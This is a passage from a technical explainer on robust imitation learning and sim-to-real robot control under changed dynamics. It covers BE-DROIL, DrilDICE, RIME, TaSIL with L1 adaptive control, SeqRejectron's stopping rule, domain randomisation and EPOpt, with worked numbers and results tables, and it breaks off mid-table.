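Under this constraint, more catching requires more tripping, which requires more transitions from walking to tripping. The adversary has to spread its budget of 0.1 over these three kinds of transition, so the share of catching rises only from 5% to 8.3%, and the loss from 0.145 to 0.175. The resulting distribution is exactly that of the rougher ground, where the robot trips on one walking step in ten.

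For this to work offline, d must include the next state. If d covered only states and actions, the flow into s would be Σ d(s̃, ã)P(s | s̃, ã), which contains the unknown kernel P. Including s′ removes P from the equation, and P can still be recovered by dividing d(s, a, s′) by its sum over s′.

The set is still larger than the original set of kernels. The radius limits the total change in d, whereas the original set limits the change in each state separately. In a state that takes up 1% of the expert's time, the adversary can replace the transitions completely while using little of the radius.

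### From the constraint to a weight on each transition

BE-DROIL attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint. The multiplier τ is the price of moving d away from the recordings. The flow constraint has one multiplier for every state and action, written Q(s, a), which a neural network represents. For each recorded transition, these determine an error

e(s, a, s′) = ℓ(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a), with a′ drawn from the expert's policy.

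Q works roughly as a forecast of the imitation loss still to come. A positive e means that the transition led to more loss than the forecast, so the adversary would like it to happen more often. Its best weight for the transition is

w = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(e/τ)),

where f is the function that defines the divergence between d and the recorded occupancy measure, and f′ is its derivative. A weight of 2 means that the transition is twice as frequent in the worst environment as in the recordings.

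Total variation corresponds to f(w) = ½|w − 1|, whose derivative has no inverse. BE-DROIL therefore uses a smooth substitute called SoftTV, f(w) = ½ log cosh(w − 1), which Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) devised in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. The weight is then the larger of 0 and 1 + artanh(2e/τ). It is about 1.42 when e/τ is 0.2 and 0.58 when e/τ is −0.2. At −0.45 it is 0, so the policy update ignores that transition. As e/τ approaches 0.5, the weight grows without limit, and above 0.5 no finite weight is best, so the training code has to keep the ratio below 0.5. SoftTV is never larger than total variation, so the bound r/(1 − γ) also holds for SoftTV, but not for KL or chi-square divergences, which can be arbitrarily large when total variation is small.

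Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the policy fixed and change Q and τ to reduce (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + r_d τ + E[−τ f(w) + w e], where s₀ is a starting state and a₀ the expert's action there.
2. Hold the weights fixed and change the policy to reduce the weighted imitation loss, E[w ℓ(s)].

The second update is behaviour cloning with a weight on each example. The first update needs many starting states, but expert recordings have few (only six different ones for Walker2d). BE-DROIL therefore treats every recorded state as a possible starting state. This common shortcut slightly changes the flow constraint.

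### Tests on simulated walkers and runners

Agrawal and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, DRBC and BE-DROIL on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The recordings ranged from 2,000 steps for the one-legged Hopper to 8,000 for the four-legged Ant. They then altered gravity, motor range, joint stiffness, damping or friction, and averaged each policy's return over 100 runs.

Behaviour cloning's performance fell quickly on all four robots, and it could not keep Hopper upright even after moderate changes. DRBC's return fell more gradually, and BE-DROIL performed best on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, BE-DROIL did best when the back joint became stiffer, but DRBC did better than BE-DROIL when damping and friction increased.

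They suggest that tuning is the reason. DRBC had a separate radius and learning rate for each robot, with r_d between 0.2 and 0.6, while BE-DROIL used the same settings for all four robots, chosen because they had worked on Ant. In preliminary runs, small adjustments to the learning rate and radius closed most of the gap on HalfCheetah. A user with recordings from only one environment would have trouble making such adjustments, because choosing a radius that works under more friction requires a test with more friction.

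Behaviour cloning and DRBC are fairly comparable because both used the same network and training schedule. BE-DROIL differed from DRBC in its objective, network, batch size, learning rate and number of training steps, so its lead can't be attributed to the flow constraint alone. Training the BE-DROIL network with equal weights would have shown how much the weights contribute.

The bounds also don't cover these tests. MuJoCo computes each next state deterministically, so under slightly stronger gravity the same action leads to a different next state. The total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions is therefore 1, even if the robot's knee is only a millimetre lower, whereas by the bound for states, DRBC's largest radius of 0.6 corresponds to a kernel radius of about 0.006 at γ = 0.99. The good results are evidence that reweighting helps in practice, but they don't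 confirm the guarantee.

### Skewed recordings and noisy experts

Seo and colleagues designed DrilDICE for a different problem, in which the dynamics and the expert stay the same, but the recordings over-represent some states, as can happen when cameras in different rooms record at different rates. DrilDICE also trains on a worst-case weighting under a flow constraint. Because the dynamics don't change, the constraint can use the nominal kernel, and the weights depend only on the state and action.

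Their experiments give some evidence on whether a flow constraint helps. In a small grid world with four rooms, they changed how often one room appeared in the recordings and trained policies with several objectives. One objective was a control that kept the flow constraint but reversed the adversary, so that it put more weight on states the policy already imitates well. The table gives the normalised scores when they changed how often the third room appeared.

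| Objective | Average score | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 88.5 | 55.3 |
| DRBC | 88.7 | 55.9 |
| Easiest states weighted up, with flow constraint | 94.2 | 76.8 |
| DrilDICE: hardest states weighted up, with flow constraint | 95.0 | 80.2 |

The control improved the average score over behaviour cloning by nearly nine tenths as much as DrilDICE did, and the other rooms showed a similar pattern. In this problem, most of the benefit seems to come from restoring a distribution of states that a real run could produce, and only a little from preparing for the worst such distribution. DRBC, which lacks the flow constraint, hardly improved on behaviour cloning, though Seo and colleagues point out that its designers meant it for changes in the dynamics. It would be useful to know whether the control does as well when the dynamics change. If it does, preparing for the worst case may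 contribute less to BE-DROIL's results than its name suggests.

Another line of work protects against unreliable demonstrators. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) keeps the dynamics fixed and lets the adversary choose the demonstrator's policy. Suppose the recorded drivers on a highway average 100 km/h and keep a certain average distance from the car ahead. The adversary may pick any driving policy with the same averages, and the learner picks the policy with the lowest loss against the worst of these. Because the learner relies on a few overall features of the demonstrations, a driver's occasional odd lane change has little influence on what it learns.

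With a logarithmic loss, this game leads to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the expert. Bashiri and colleagues also made the game much easier to solve by reducing the number of variables. Earlier work assigned a probability to every deterministic policy, which takes 2⁵⁰ variables (about a quadrillion) for 10 states, 2 actions and 5 time steps. Bashiri and colleagues instead use the probability of each state and action at each step, which takes only 100. Their paper and the BE-DROIL paper both use the abbreviation DROIL, but for different kinds of robustness, and a policy that is robust in one sense may not be robust in the other.

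### Robust search in a pretrained model

DRBC and BE-DROIL train a new network for every task, whereas the third approach, RBFM, starts from a behaviour foundation model, which learns many behaviours in advance from reward-free exploratory data. In the version Agrawal and colleagues used, each behaviour has a task vector z of 50 numbers. One network, B(s′), represents a state, and another, F(s, a, z), represents where the policy for z will go after taking action a in state s. Their inner product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how much discounted time that policy will later spend in s′, relative to how common s′ is in the exploratory data.

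If a task has a reward, the value of an action is the reward summed over the states that follow. This is approximately F(s, a, z)·z, where z is the average over states of B(s) times the reward in s. The policy for z picks the action with the highest value. Without a reward, the usual way to imitate an expert is to search for the z whose policy has the lowest average loss on the demonstrations.

RBFM changes only this search and leaves the pretrained networks as they are. RBFM-Light uses the same set as DRBC and adds one number, λ, to the search. RBFM-Heavy uses BE-DROIL's flow constraint and weights, with a small network for Q that takes F's output as input.

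Both versions used a very large radius, 0.8, which was the best of five values tested with RBFM-Heavy on one task. In each batch of 512 recorded steps, RBFM-Light's adversary puts 80% of the weight on the single step with the highest loss and spreads the rest over the worst fifth of the batch. In theory, the radius has no effect on RBFM-Heavy, because the SoftTV divergence between two distributions can't exceed ½ + ½ log cosh 1, or about 0.72. Only the flow constraint and the range of recorded transitions limit its adversary. The exact optimum has τ = 0, where the weight formula gives infinite weights to some transitions. Training stops after 5,000 steps, so the weights in use probably depend on how far τ has fallen by then.

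The tests used a walker, a four-legged robot and a running cheetah, with four tasks each, such as standing, running backwards or doing a flip. The paper counts 60 tasks in total across three physical changes per robot and three sources of pretraining data for the walker. Each policy learned from four demonstrations. RBFM-Heavy usually had the highest return, followed by RBFM-Light and then the ordinary search, and the gaps widened as the physical changes grew. Under moderate joint friction, the cheetah's return fell almost to zero with the ordinary search, while RBFM-Heavy kept much of its return.

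All three methods collapsed when the robot's motors could no longer receive strong enough commands. Tests of some other changes stopped before the point of collapse. For example, the cheetah's motors lost at most 30% of their strength, because a 40% loss left them too weak for any useful movement. The results also depend on pretraining, as the methods showed no consistent ranking with 100,000 exploratory transitions instead of a million.

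For each task, RBFM-Light's search took 5 minutes and RBFM-Heavy's took 10, compared with 5 hours 23 minutes for DRBC and 6 hours 10 minutes for BE-DROIL. RBFM also needed 14 hours of pretraining, so it saves time overall only from the third task on the same robot. When the walker became heavier, both RBFM versions had higher returns than DRBC and BE-DROIL throughout the test.

However, the demonstrations came from a pretrained behaviour foundation model rather than an independent expert. If the learner searched that same model, some task vector reproduces the expert exactly and has zero loss under every weighting. The robust and ordinary objectives would then share an optimum, and the differences in return would have to come from the search process. The choice of expert may also favour RBFM over DRBC and BE-DROIL, whose networks have to approximate the expert's policy from scratch. Human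 demonstrations would be a harder test.

### What the demonstrations cannot supply

All of these methods reweight recorded examples, so they can't add states that the recordings lack. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) notes that behaviour cloning can't learn recoveries that the demonstrations don't show, and these methods share that limitation. A total variation set of kernels allows transitions to new states, but the dual form takes ℓ_max over recorded states only, because the expert's actions in other states are unknown.

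The calculated worst case can therefore be too low. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the worst-case loss was 0.28. But if torques range from −1 to 1, the squared difference can be as high as 4. If an environment moved 10% of the expert's time from the easy states to an unrecorded state with that loss, the average loss would rise to 0.58. The designer can reduce this risk by pushing the robot during the demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries, but that requires new recordings.

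Reweighting also has no effect on a policy that already fits every demonstration. If the loss is zero in all recorded states, it is zero under every weighting, and behaviour cloning has already solved the robust problem. Seo and colleagues set such cases aside as trivial and used policies that could not fit every state. The simple policy with a single torque benefited from weights because fitting one kind of state better meant fitting another worse. A large network faces less of this trade-off. The DRBC network for Hopper has roughly 70,000 parameters and only 2,000 recorded steps to fit. As its training loss approaches zero, the robust and ordinary objectives converge, and its actions between the recorded states depend mainly on the network and the training procedure. The weights can still influence which states it fits first, which may explain some of the measured gains, but the theory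 doesn't cover that effect.

The most basic limit is that the objective treats the expert's policy as correct in every environment. The toy robot can step fast or carefully. Fast steps are best on the dry floor, so an expert trained there always steps fast. A perfect clone of this expert has zero imitation loss under every kernel in the set, but on the wet floor its return is about 40% lower than a careful robot's. Robust reinforcement learning finds the careful policy because falls reduce the reward, while robust imitation counts every careful step as an error.

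How much this matters depends on what the expert's rule responds to. If the expert corrects its balance according to how far the robot leans, the same rule may work on many floors, and a wet floor mainly makes large leans more common. It then makes sense to give more weight to the few large leans in the recordings. The MuJoCo results suggest that the experts' rules still worked reasonably well under moderate changes, since imitators of those rules kept much of their return. Running the expert itself in the altered simulator would show the return that a perfect imitator would get there. But if walking on a wet floor requires shorter steps and the expert never takes them, the imitator has to learn them from another source, such as a second expert who learned to walk on wet floors.

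## Imitation with several experts, a corrective controller or the option to stop

More experts, a model of the robot's physics or permission to stop can each make up for part of what one expert's recordings lack.

### Experts in several environments

Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, combine experts who learned under different dynamics, such as on a dry floor and on a wet one. Their method, RIME, takes N environments and demonstrations from a separate expert in each. It looks for the policy π that minimises

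E[Σⱼ λⱼ(s) D(π(· | s), πⱼ(· | s))],

where πⱼ is the expert from environment j, the weights λⱼ(s) sum to 1, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The expectation is over the states that the learner itself visits in the N environments, so it includes states it reaches after its own mistakes.

The recordings don't show what the experts would do in all of those states. RIME therefore trains discriminators, as does GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a popular method from 2016. The discriminator Dᵢⱼ(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from expert j rather than from the learner in environment i. The learner then changes its policy to reduce

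Σᵢ E[maxⱼ log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s, a))].

For each state and action, the maximum selects the expert that the learner resembles least. The objective therefore takes the worst case over experts, while the sum weights all environments equally. Because of the maximum, RIME also works best when the experts roughly agree. If, in some state, the dry-floor expert always steps fast and the wet-floor expert always steps carefully, a perfect discriminator for either expert gives the other's step the worst possible score, so both steps score the same under the objective.

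Chae and colleagues tested RIME on four simulated robots. For the one-legged Hopper, they recorded 50 runs from each of two experts, one at 50% of normal gravity and the other at 150%, and let the learner practise in both environments. They then measured its return at 21 gravity levels across that range, and repeated the experiment with a third expert at normal gravity.

| Method | Two experts: mean | Two experts: lowest | Three experts: mean | Three experts: lowest |
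|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 | 2,332 | 3,164 | 2,316 |
| Occupancy matching, one worst expert per environment | 2,020 | 1,354 | 2,879 | 2,261 |
| GAIL with all experts pooled | 1,798 | 959 | 2,905 | 2,290 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,130 | 649 | 799 | 448 |

With two experts, RIME performed far better than the other methods at gravity levels it had not trained on. With a third expert, the other two adversarial methods almost matched RIME's lowest return. On the two-legged Walker2d, however, RIME's lowest return with three experts was still nearly twice that of pooled GAIL. On the four-legged Ant, adding the third expert reduced RIME's lowest return from 3,910 to 3,485.

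One argument for RIME is weaker than the experimental evidence for it. Chae and colleagues avoid matching occupancy measures because, they argue, a mixture of occupancy measures from several environments may not determine the policy. But if a single policy acts in all the environments, dividing the mixture's weight on each state-action pair by its weight on the state recovers π(a | s).

RIME's main drawback is that the learner has to practise in every sampled environment, for 10 million steps in these tests. When Chae and colleagues kept the experts from several environments but let the learner practise only in the nominal one, it did better than a learner with one expert but fell well short of full RIME. RIME therefore suits a designer who has no reward function but has a simulator with adjustable physics and can find an expert for each setting.

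### Inferring the reward instead of copying the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning can also avoid copying steps that suit only the expert's floor, because the learner infers a reward and plans with it under its own dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lets the reward depend only on the state, since the best action for a given goal changes with the dynamics. If the state includes speed, an expert who walks fast and rarely falls gives evidence that both speed and staying upright are valuable. A learner that plans with such a reward on a wet floor can discover careful steps by itself.

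Viano and colleagues start from a standard method that considers the policies that spend the same share of time in each state as the expert did, and chooses the most random one. Under different dynamics, there may be no such policy. The toy robot spends 50% of its discounted time upright when it steps fast on the dry floor, but at most 40% on the wet floor, even with careful steps. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a match is possible.

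They also bound the return that a learner loses because its demonstrations come from different dynamics. If rewards lie between −R and R, and next-state distributions differ by at most r in total variation, the loss is at most

2γRr/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and r = 0.04, the bound is 792. If rewards also can't be negative, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the bound is informative only when r is below about 0.005. Viano and colleagues show that it can't be improved in general.

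The robust version matches the expert's occupancy measure under the worst dynamics in a contamination set around the learner's own environment. The designer makes this set large enough to include the expert's environment. During training, an opponent that sometimes picks the action in the learner's place simulates the altered dynamics, so the learner needs to practise in only one environment. The opponent can cause only transitions that some available action could cause, which limits the changes it can simulate. In tests on finite and continuous problems, the robust version performed more steadily than the standard one when the dynamics differed. But the learner still has to practise in the environment where it will work, or in a good model of it.

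### A controller that cancels disturbances

If a gust pushes a drone sideways, a second controller can push back so that the drone moves almost as it would in still air, and the drone may not need a new policy. This leaves two sources of error, imperfect imitation and the difference between the real system and its model. A line of work from 2025 and 2026 treats them separately.

Taylor Series Imitation Learning, or TaSIL (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reduces the imitation error by training the policy to match the expert's actions and their derivatives with respect to the state. Suppose an expert walker corrects every lean with a torque of −2 times the lean, but hardly leans in the recordings. A clone that always applies zero torque fits those recordings almost perfectly, yet never corrects a lean. TaSIL penalises this clone heavily because its derivative is 0 instead of −2.

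The argument for derivatives needs a stable expert. With the expert in control, runs from different starting states must converge, and a small error in the commands must cause only a small deviation. Let C be the largest deviation per unit of command error, e₀ the largest action error on the recorded states, and e₁ the largest error in the derivative. At a distance G from the expert's path, the action error is at most about e₀ + e₁G. The largest deviation G therefore satisfies

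G ≤ C(e₀ + e₁G), which gives G ≤ Ce₀/(1 − Ce₁) if Ce₁ is below 1.

With C = 5 and e₀ = 0.01, G is at most 0.1 when e₁ = 0.1, but the bound grows without limit as e₁ approaches 0.2. Behaviour cloning controls only e₀. Pfrommer and colleagues show that controlling e₀ is enough for very stable experts, whose deviations shrink faster than the command errors that cause them. For less stable experts, the learner must also match one or more derivatives of the expert's policy.

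A human demonstrator can't report derivatives. Comparing the expert's actions in neighbouring states gives an estimate, but the expert must then also supply actions for states just off the recorded path. TaSIL is easiest to use when the expert is a computer program, such as a slow planner that a fast network has to replace.

Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) combined TaSIL with L1 adaptive control in another paper called *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, this one with the subtitle *Layered Control Architecture for Certifiable Autonomy*. The L1 controller needs no training data and works in three steps:

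1. A predictor runs the nominal model alongside the real system and gives it the same commands.
2. At short intervals, the controller estimates the disturbance from the difference between the predicted and measured states.
3. It smooths this estimate with a filter and subtracts it from the policy's next command.

The total imitation gap is the largest average distance, at any time during the run, between the real system and the expert's run in the nominal model. To split it, imagine a third run in which the learned policy acts in the nominal model without disturbances. By the triangle inequality,

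total gap ≤ (learned policy to expert, both in the model) + (real system to learned policy in the model).

TaSIL bounds the first term and the L1 controller bounds the second. With n demonstrations, TaSIL's bound shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, so it becomes nearly six times smaller when n goes from 20 to 200. The L1 controller's bound doesn't depend on n, because the number of demonstrations has no effect on the wind.

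The guarantee requires a good deal of knowledge about the system:

- The designer must know how commands affect the state, and must have limits on how fast the unknown forces and noise can grow with the state.
- Under the expert, any two runs of the nominal model must converge at a known exponential rate, whatever their starting states.
- The expert and the learned policy must both be smooth, with known limits on how fast their actions and derivatives change.
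- The nominal model must be accurate along the expert's recorded runs.

The proof is also incomplete. The L1 bound needs the learned policy to keep the nominal system within limits, which TaSIL doesn't ensure by itself. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore state the combined result for the recorded starting states, not for the whole distribution they came from. In their simulation of a system with four state variables, TaSIL alone became unstable under the disturbances, and adding the L1 controller kept the gap bounded.

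In July 2026, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, also changed how the policy trains. They train it on the worst distribution of states within a Wasserstein ball of radius r around each recorded state. They have no expert actions for these nearby states, so they extrapolate from the expert's action and derivative at the recorded state. A second term penalises the policy if the worst-case CVaR of its next state lies outside a safe region. For n straight boundaries and an accepted risk δ, this amounts to keeping a distance of r/√(δ/n) from each boundary. With r = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and two boundaries, that distance is about 0.09.

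The method was tested on a simulated drone that had learned from ten expert flights around a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region ended at 0.8 in two directions, so the expert's path touched its edge. When trained with TaSIL, the drone followed the circle in calm conditions but strayed from it under disturbances. Adding the L1 controller brought it closer to the circle. The drone entered the unsafe region in all three cases. With the new training and the L1 controller, it followed the expert closely on the side of the circle away from the boundaries and flew inside the circle near them.

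The study changed the robust loss and the safety penalty together, so it doesn't show how much the robust loss contributes. The penalty probably explains the avoidance, since an accurate imitator would have flown along the edge. The simulated disturbances also acted through the same channels as the drone's commands, which is the case an L1 controller handles best.

In principle, designers could take the radius r from the L1 controller's guarantee instead of guessing it. But that guarantee depends on the learned policy, which depends on r, so Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose r by trial.

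The approach tries to make the real system behave like the nominal one. This is sensible for wind or a slightly heavier load, but correcting the motor commands cannot restore grip on a wet floor.

### Learning from experience after a shift

A policy can also keep learning during use. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) describes RAIL, which first trains a policy on expert demonstrations and a larger set of recordings of mixed quality. A discriminator estimates how expert-like each recorded action is, and the policy copies the better ones more strongly. During use, RAIL checks how likely the current state is under the training data. If the likelihood stays low for about 20 steps, RAIL retrains the policy on its own recent actions, again weighted by the discriminator.

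In tests on four simulated robots, updating in this way improved returns more than GAIL did, and waiting for a persistent shift cut training time by about 54% compared with constant updates. However, the shift in these tests was random noise added to the state, not a change in friction or mass. RAIL also has no access to an expert during use, so it can't learn an action that the new environment requires if that action appears in neither the recordings nor its own attempts.

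### When the environments share no states

All of these methods train policies that keep acting, however unfamiliar the situation. Goel and colleagues let the policy stop, so they need no limit on how far the dynamics may shift. The learner has demonstrations with states and actions from the training environment, and recordings of the same expert in the test environment that show only the states. For a self-driving car, these could be full logs from an instrumented fleet in one city and dashcam footage, without steering commands, from another.

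If the two environments share no states, demonstrations can't show what the expert would do in the test environment, and neither can the footage, because the test dynamics are unknown. Two possible experts could act identically in training, but one could turn left and the other right in every test state. The same sequence of states could come from left turns under one set of dynamics or from right turns under another. Either turn is wrong for one of the two experts, and a learner that tosses a coin is wrong half the time. If every wrong turn has a high cost, no learner that has to act can guarantee a low cost.

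A solution therefore consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. In the training environment, the policy should rarely stop. In the test environment, its cost up to the stop should be close to the expert's under the same stopping rule. Goel and colleagues call this difference in cost regret, although it compares the policy with the expert and not with the best possible policy. Both requirements are necessary because a policy could meet the first by never stopping and the second by always stopping.

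### SeqRejectron and its validators

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest for deterministic policies:

1. From a finite class of policies that includes the expert, keep those that agree with every recorded action.
2. Pick any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the test recordings to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

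Each validator is a different explanation of what the expert was doing. If they all select the same action, the learner takes it. Using every remaining policy as a validator would be safest in the test environment, but some would select different actions even in ordinary training states that the demonstrations missed, so the learner would stop too often.

A symmetry argument shows why a small set is enough. Suppose an opponent draws the true expert at random from some distribution over the remaining policies, and we draw K validators from the same distribution. On any test recording, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy. The validators react too late only if the expert disagrees before all of them, which happens with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 20 validators, that is less than 5%, regardless of the length of the run or the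 number of states. The minimax theorem then implies that one way of drawing validators works against every possible expert.

The guarantee has two adjustable numbers. The tolerance η controls how often the validators may react too late, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. SeqRejectron draws log₂(5/δ) sets of 2/η validators each, with both numbers rounded up, and combines them. For a class of |Π| policies, define

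Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × ln|Π| + ln(5/δ).

With m demonstrations from the training environment, the probability of stopping there is at most Z/m, because the base policy and all the validators agree with the expert in every demonstration. If they often disagreed with the expert in that environment, the m demonstrations would almost certainly have included a disagreement.

With a million policies, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are 7 sets of 20 validators. Z is then 141 × 13.8 + 4.6, or about 1,953, so 20,000 demonstrations give a stopping rate of at most 9.8%.

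With n recordings from the test environment, and ignoring a small computational error, the regret before stopping is at most

C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

where C is the highest possible cost of a run. With n = 20,000, this is 0.53C, which is a weak promise. A million test recordings would reduce it to 0.13C. Reducing η instead requires more validators. At η = 0.01, the bound on the stopping rate rises from 9.8% to 97%.

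A million policies is also a small class. A network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each can represent 2³²⁰⁰⁰ policies, and the same stopping rate would take about 32 million demonstrations. The bound is most useful for showing what the difficulty depends on. The length of the run affects the bound only through C and the size of the class.

A single disagreement between randomised policies is weak evidence, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences between the base policy's action probabilities and those of each validator. It stops when the sum for any validator exceeds a budget.

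### Handing over to the expert

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in which the expert takes over when the learner stops. They trained several clones on 30 demonstrations and used some of them as validators. The table shows how far this version closed the gap in return between the plain clone and the expert in the test environment.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Handovers in training environment |
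|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The expert had trained in both environments, which accounts for part of this success. Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only on Pendulum, where randomly chosen validators left 27% of the gap open at a handover rate of 5%, compared with 0.2% for SeqRejectron. Having validators that could disagree at all mattered more. On BipedalWalker, ordinary clones closed 16% of the gap, while clones that Goel and colleagues had also trained to disagree with the base policy on the test recordings closed 51%.

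The method helps less when a shift doesn't lead to unfamiliar states. When BipedalWalker was shoved once at the start of a run, its later states resembled those in training, and the handovers closed none of the gap. Handing over late can even do harm. In one version of Space Invaders, the expert took over from such bad positions that the clone did better alone.

The regret guarantee covers only the time before the policy stops. It doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the test environment, and if the training and test environments share no states, the policy may stop in every run. Goel and colleagues also analyse the cost of the whole run when the expert takes over, but they assume that the expert is always available and handing over adds no cost. Without an expert, the designer has to provide a safe way to stop. A car can often pull over, but a walking robot that stops mid-stride falls,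 and the fall doesn't count towards its regret.

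## Training on randomised and adversarial simulators

A robot that can't stop safely needs a policy that keeps it walking on a wet floor. A designer with a reward function and a simulator with adjustable physics can train the policy on simulated wet floors before the robot walks on a real one. The designer has to choose which physics settings to train on and how much weight to give each.

### Domain randomisation

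Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings at random for each training example or run. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to images. They wanted a network that could locate an object on a real table from one webcam picture, after learning the task from simulated pictures. They made each training picture in four steps:

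1. Put the object and up to ten distracting objects at random positions on a simulated table.
2. Give every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern.
3. Vary the lights, and move the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm.
4. Render the picture and store it with the object's true coordinates.

Supervised learning then trained the network to predict the coordinates. The training pictures did not look realistic, but with enough variety among them, a real room can resemble just another variation. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using these predictions picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy depended on which features of the pictures were varied. When the training pictures contained no distracting objects, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

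*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the objective as an average loss over relevant properties, such as the object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. The right answer doesn't depend on texture, so one network can be right for every texture without compromise. Averaging over friction can force a compromise, because the best action often depends on friction.

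Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. If θ stands for the simulator settings and p for the distribution they come from, the objective is

maximise over π the average of V(π, M_θ), with θ drawn from p.

Each round of training had three steps:

1. Draw a target and 95 settings, including masses, friction, damping, sensor noise and the delay between actions.
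2. Run the current policy for 100 steps, or about four seconds.
3. Store the run, and update the policy on a batch of stored runs.

Training took about 100 million steps, simulated in eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. On the real arm, a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts, while a memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed all ten. Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one setting held fixed. Success fell most without sensor noise (to 25%) and with a fixed delay between actions (to 29%), two settings that a designer thinking only of masses and friction would have missed. It fell less with fixed puck friction (to 48%) and fixed link masses (to 64%).

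The objective is an average, so it does not guarantee good performance under the worst combination of settings. If a simulator draws ten settings independently and uniformly, all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges once in ten billion runs, and failing there has almost no effect on the average. The distribution also matters, even when the range stays the same. Peng and colleagues drew the puck's friction from between 0.1 and 5 uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 41% of the draws below 0.5. A uniform distribution over the same range would put 8% there, so failures on slippery tables would affect the average a fifth as much.

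### Wide ranges

A wide range is more likely to include the real environment, but it can make a policy overly conservative. If the designer widens the range until half of the floors are wet, Careful replaces Fast as the gait with the best average return, and the robot's return on every dry floor falls by a fifth.

Domain randomisation can also fail because training doesn't find a good policy for the randomised range. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah with its friction scaled by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.9, and its torso mass by one between 0.5 and 1.5. Over those same ranges, the resulting policy's average return was 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained without randomisation. The randomised policy did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues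 attributed this to the objective of maximising average return, and partly to difficulties in optimisation. The objective can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained without randomisation did better on it. When the researchers changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy.

One remedy is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this at OpenAI:

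1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real robot.
2. Train on settings drawn from the current ranges.
3. In some runs, fix one setting at an end of its range, draw the others at random and record how well the policy does.
4. Once there are enough results for that end, move it outwards if their average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². Akkaya and colleagues first compared automatic ranges with hand-chosen ones on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand. After about two weeks of training with each method, policies averaged 2.7 consecutive successful turns on the real hand with hand-chosen ranges and 13.3 with automatic ones. A policy trained for longer reached 32.0, out of a maximum of 50. Policies trained on a wide fixed range from the start learned much more slowly.

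For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the solution and the robot hand carried it out. A fully scrambled cube took 43 moves. In ten attempts, the best policy averaged 26.8 moves, got at least halfway six times and finished twice. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured them instead, the policy never finished. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

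Training a robot to walk now takes far less computation than it used to. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They randomised the dynamics and terrain and pushed the simulated robots during training, and the policies then worked on the real robots.

Automatic widening still optimises an average, although the extra runs at the ends of each range give extreme settings more weight. The ranges stop growing where the policy starts to fail, which may not match the limits of plausible environments. The method also tests one extreme at a time, so a policy can pass at both ends of every range and still fail when several settings are extreme together.

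### Training on the worst simulators

EPOpt moves the objective towards the worst case. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximise the CVaR of the return, here the average over the worst fraction α of simulators. At α = 1 this is domain randomisation. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw 240 simulators from the distribution.
2. Run the policy once in each.
3. Keep the fraction α of runs with the lowest returns.
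4. Update the policy on those runs only.

In their main experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues used the one-legged Hopper with random torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They then tested each policy on a grid of settings.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
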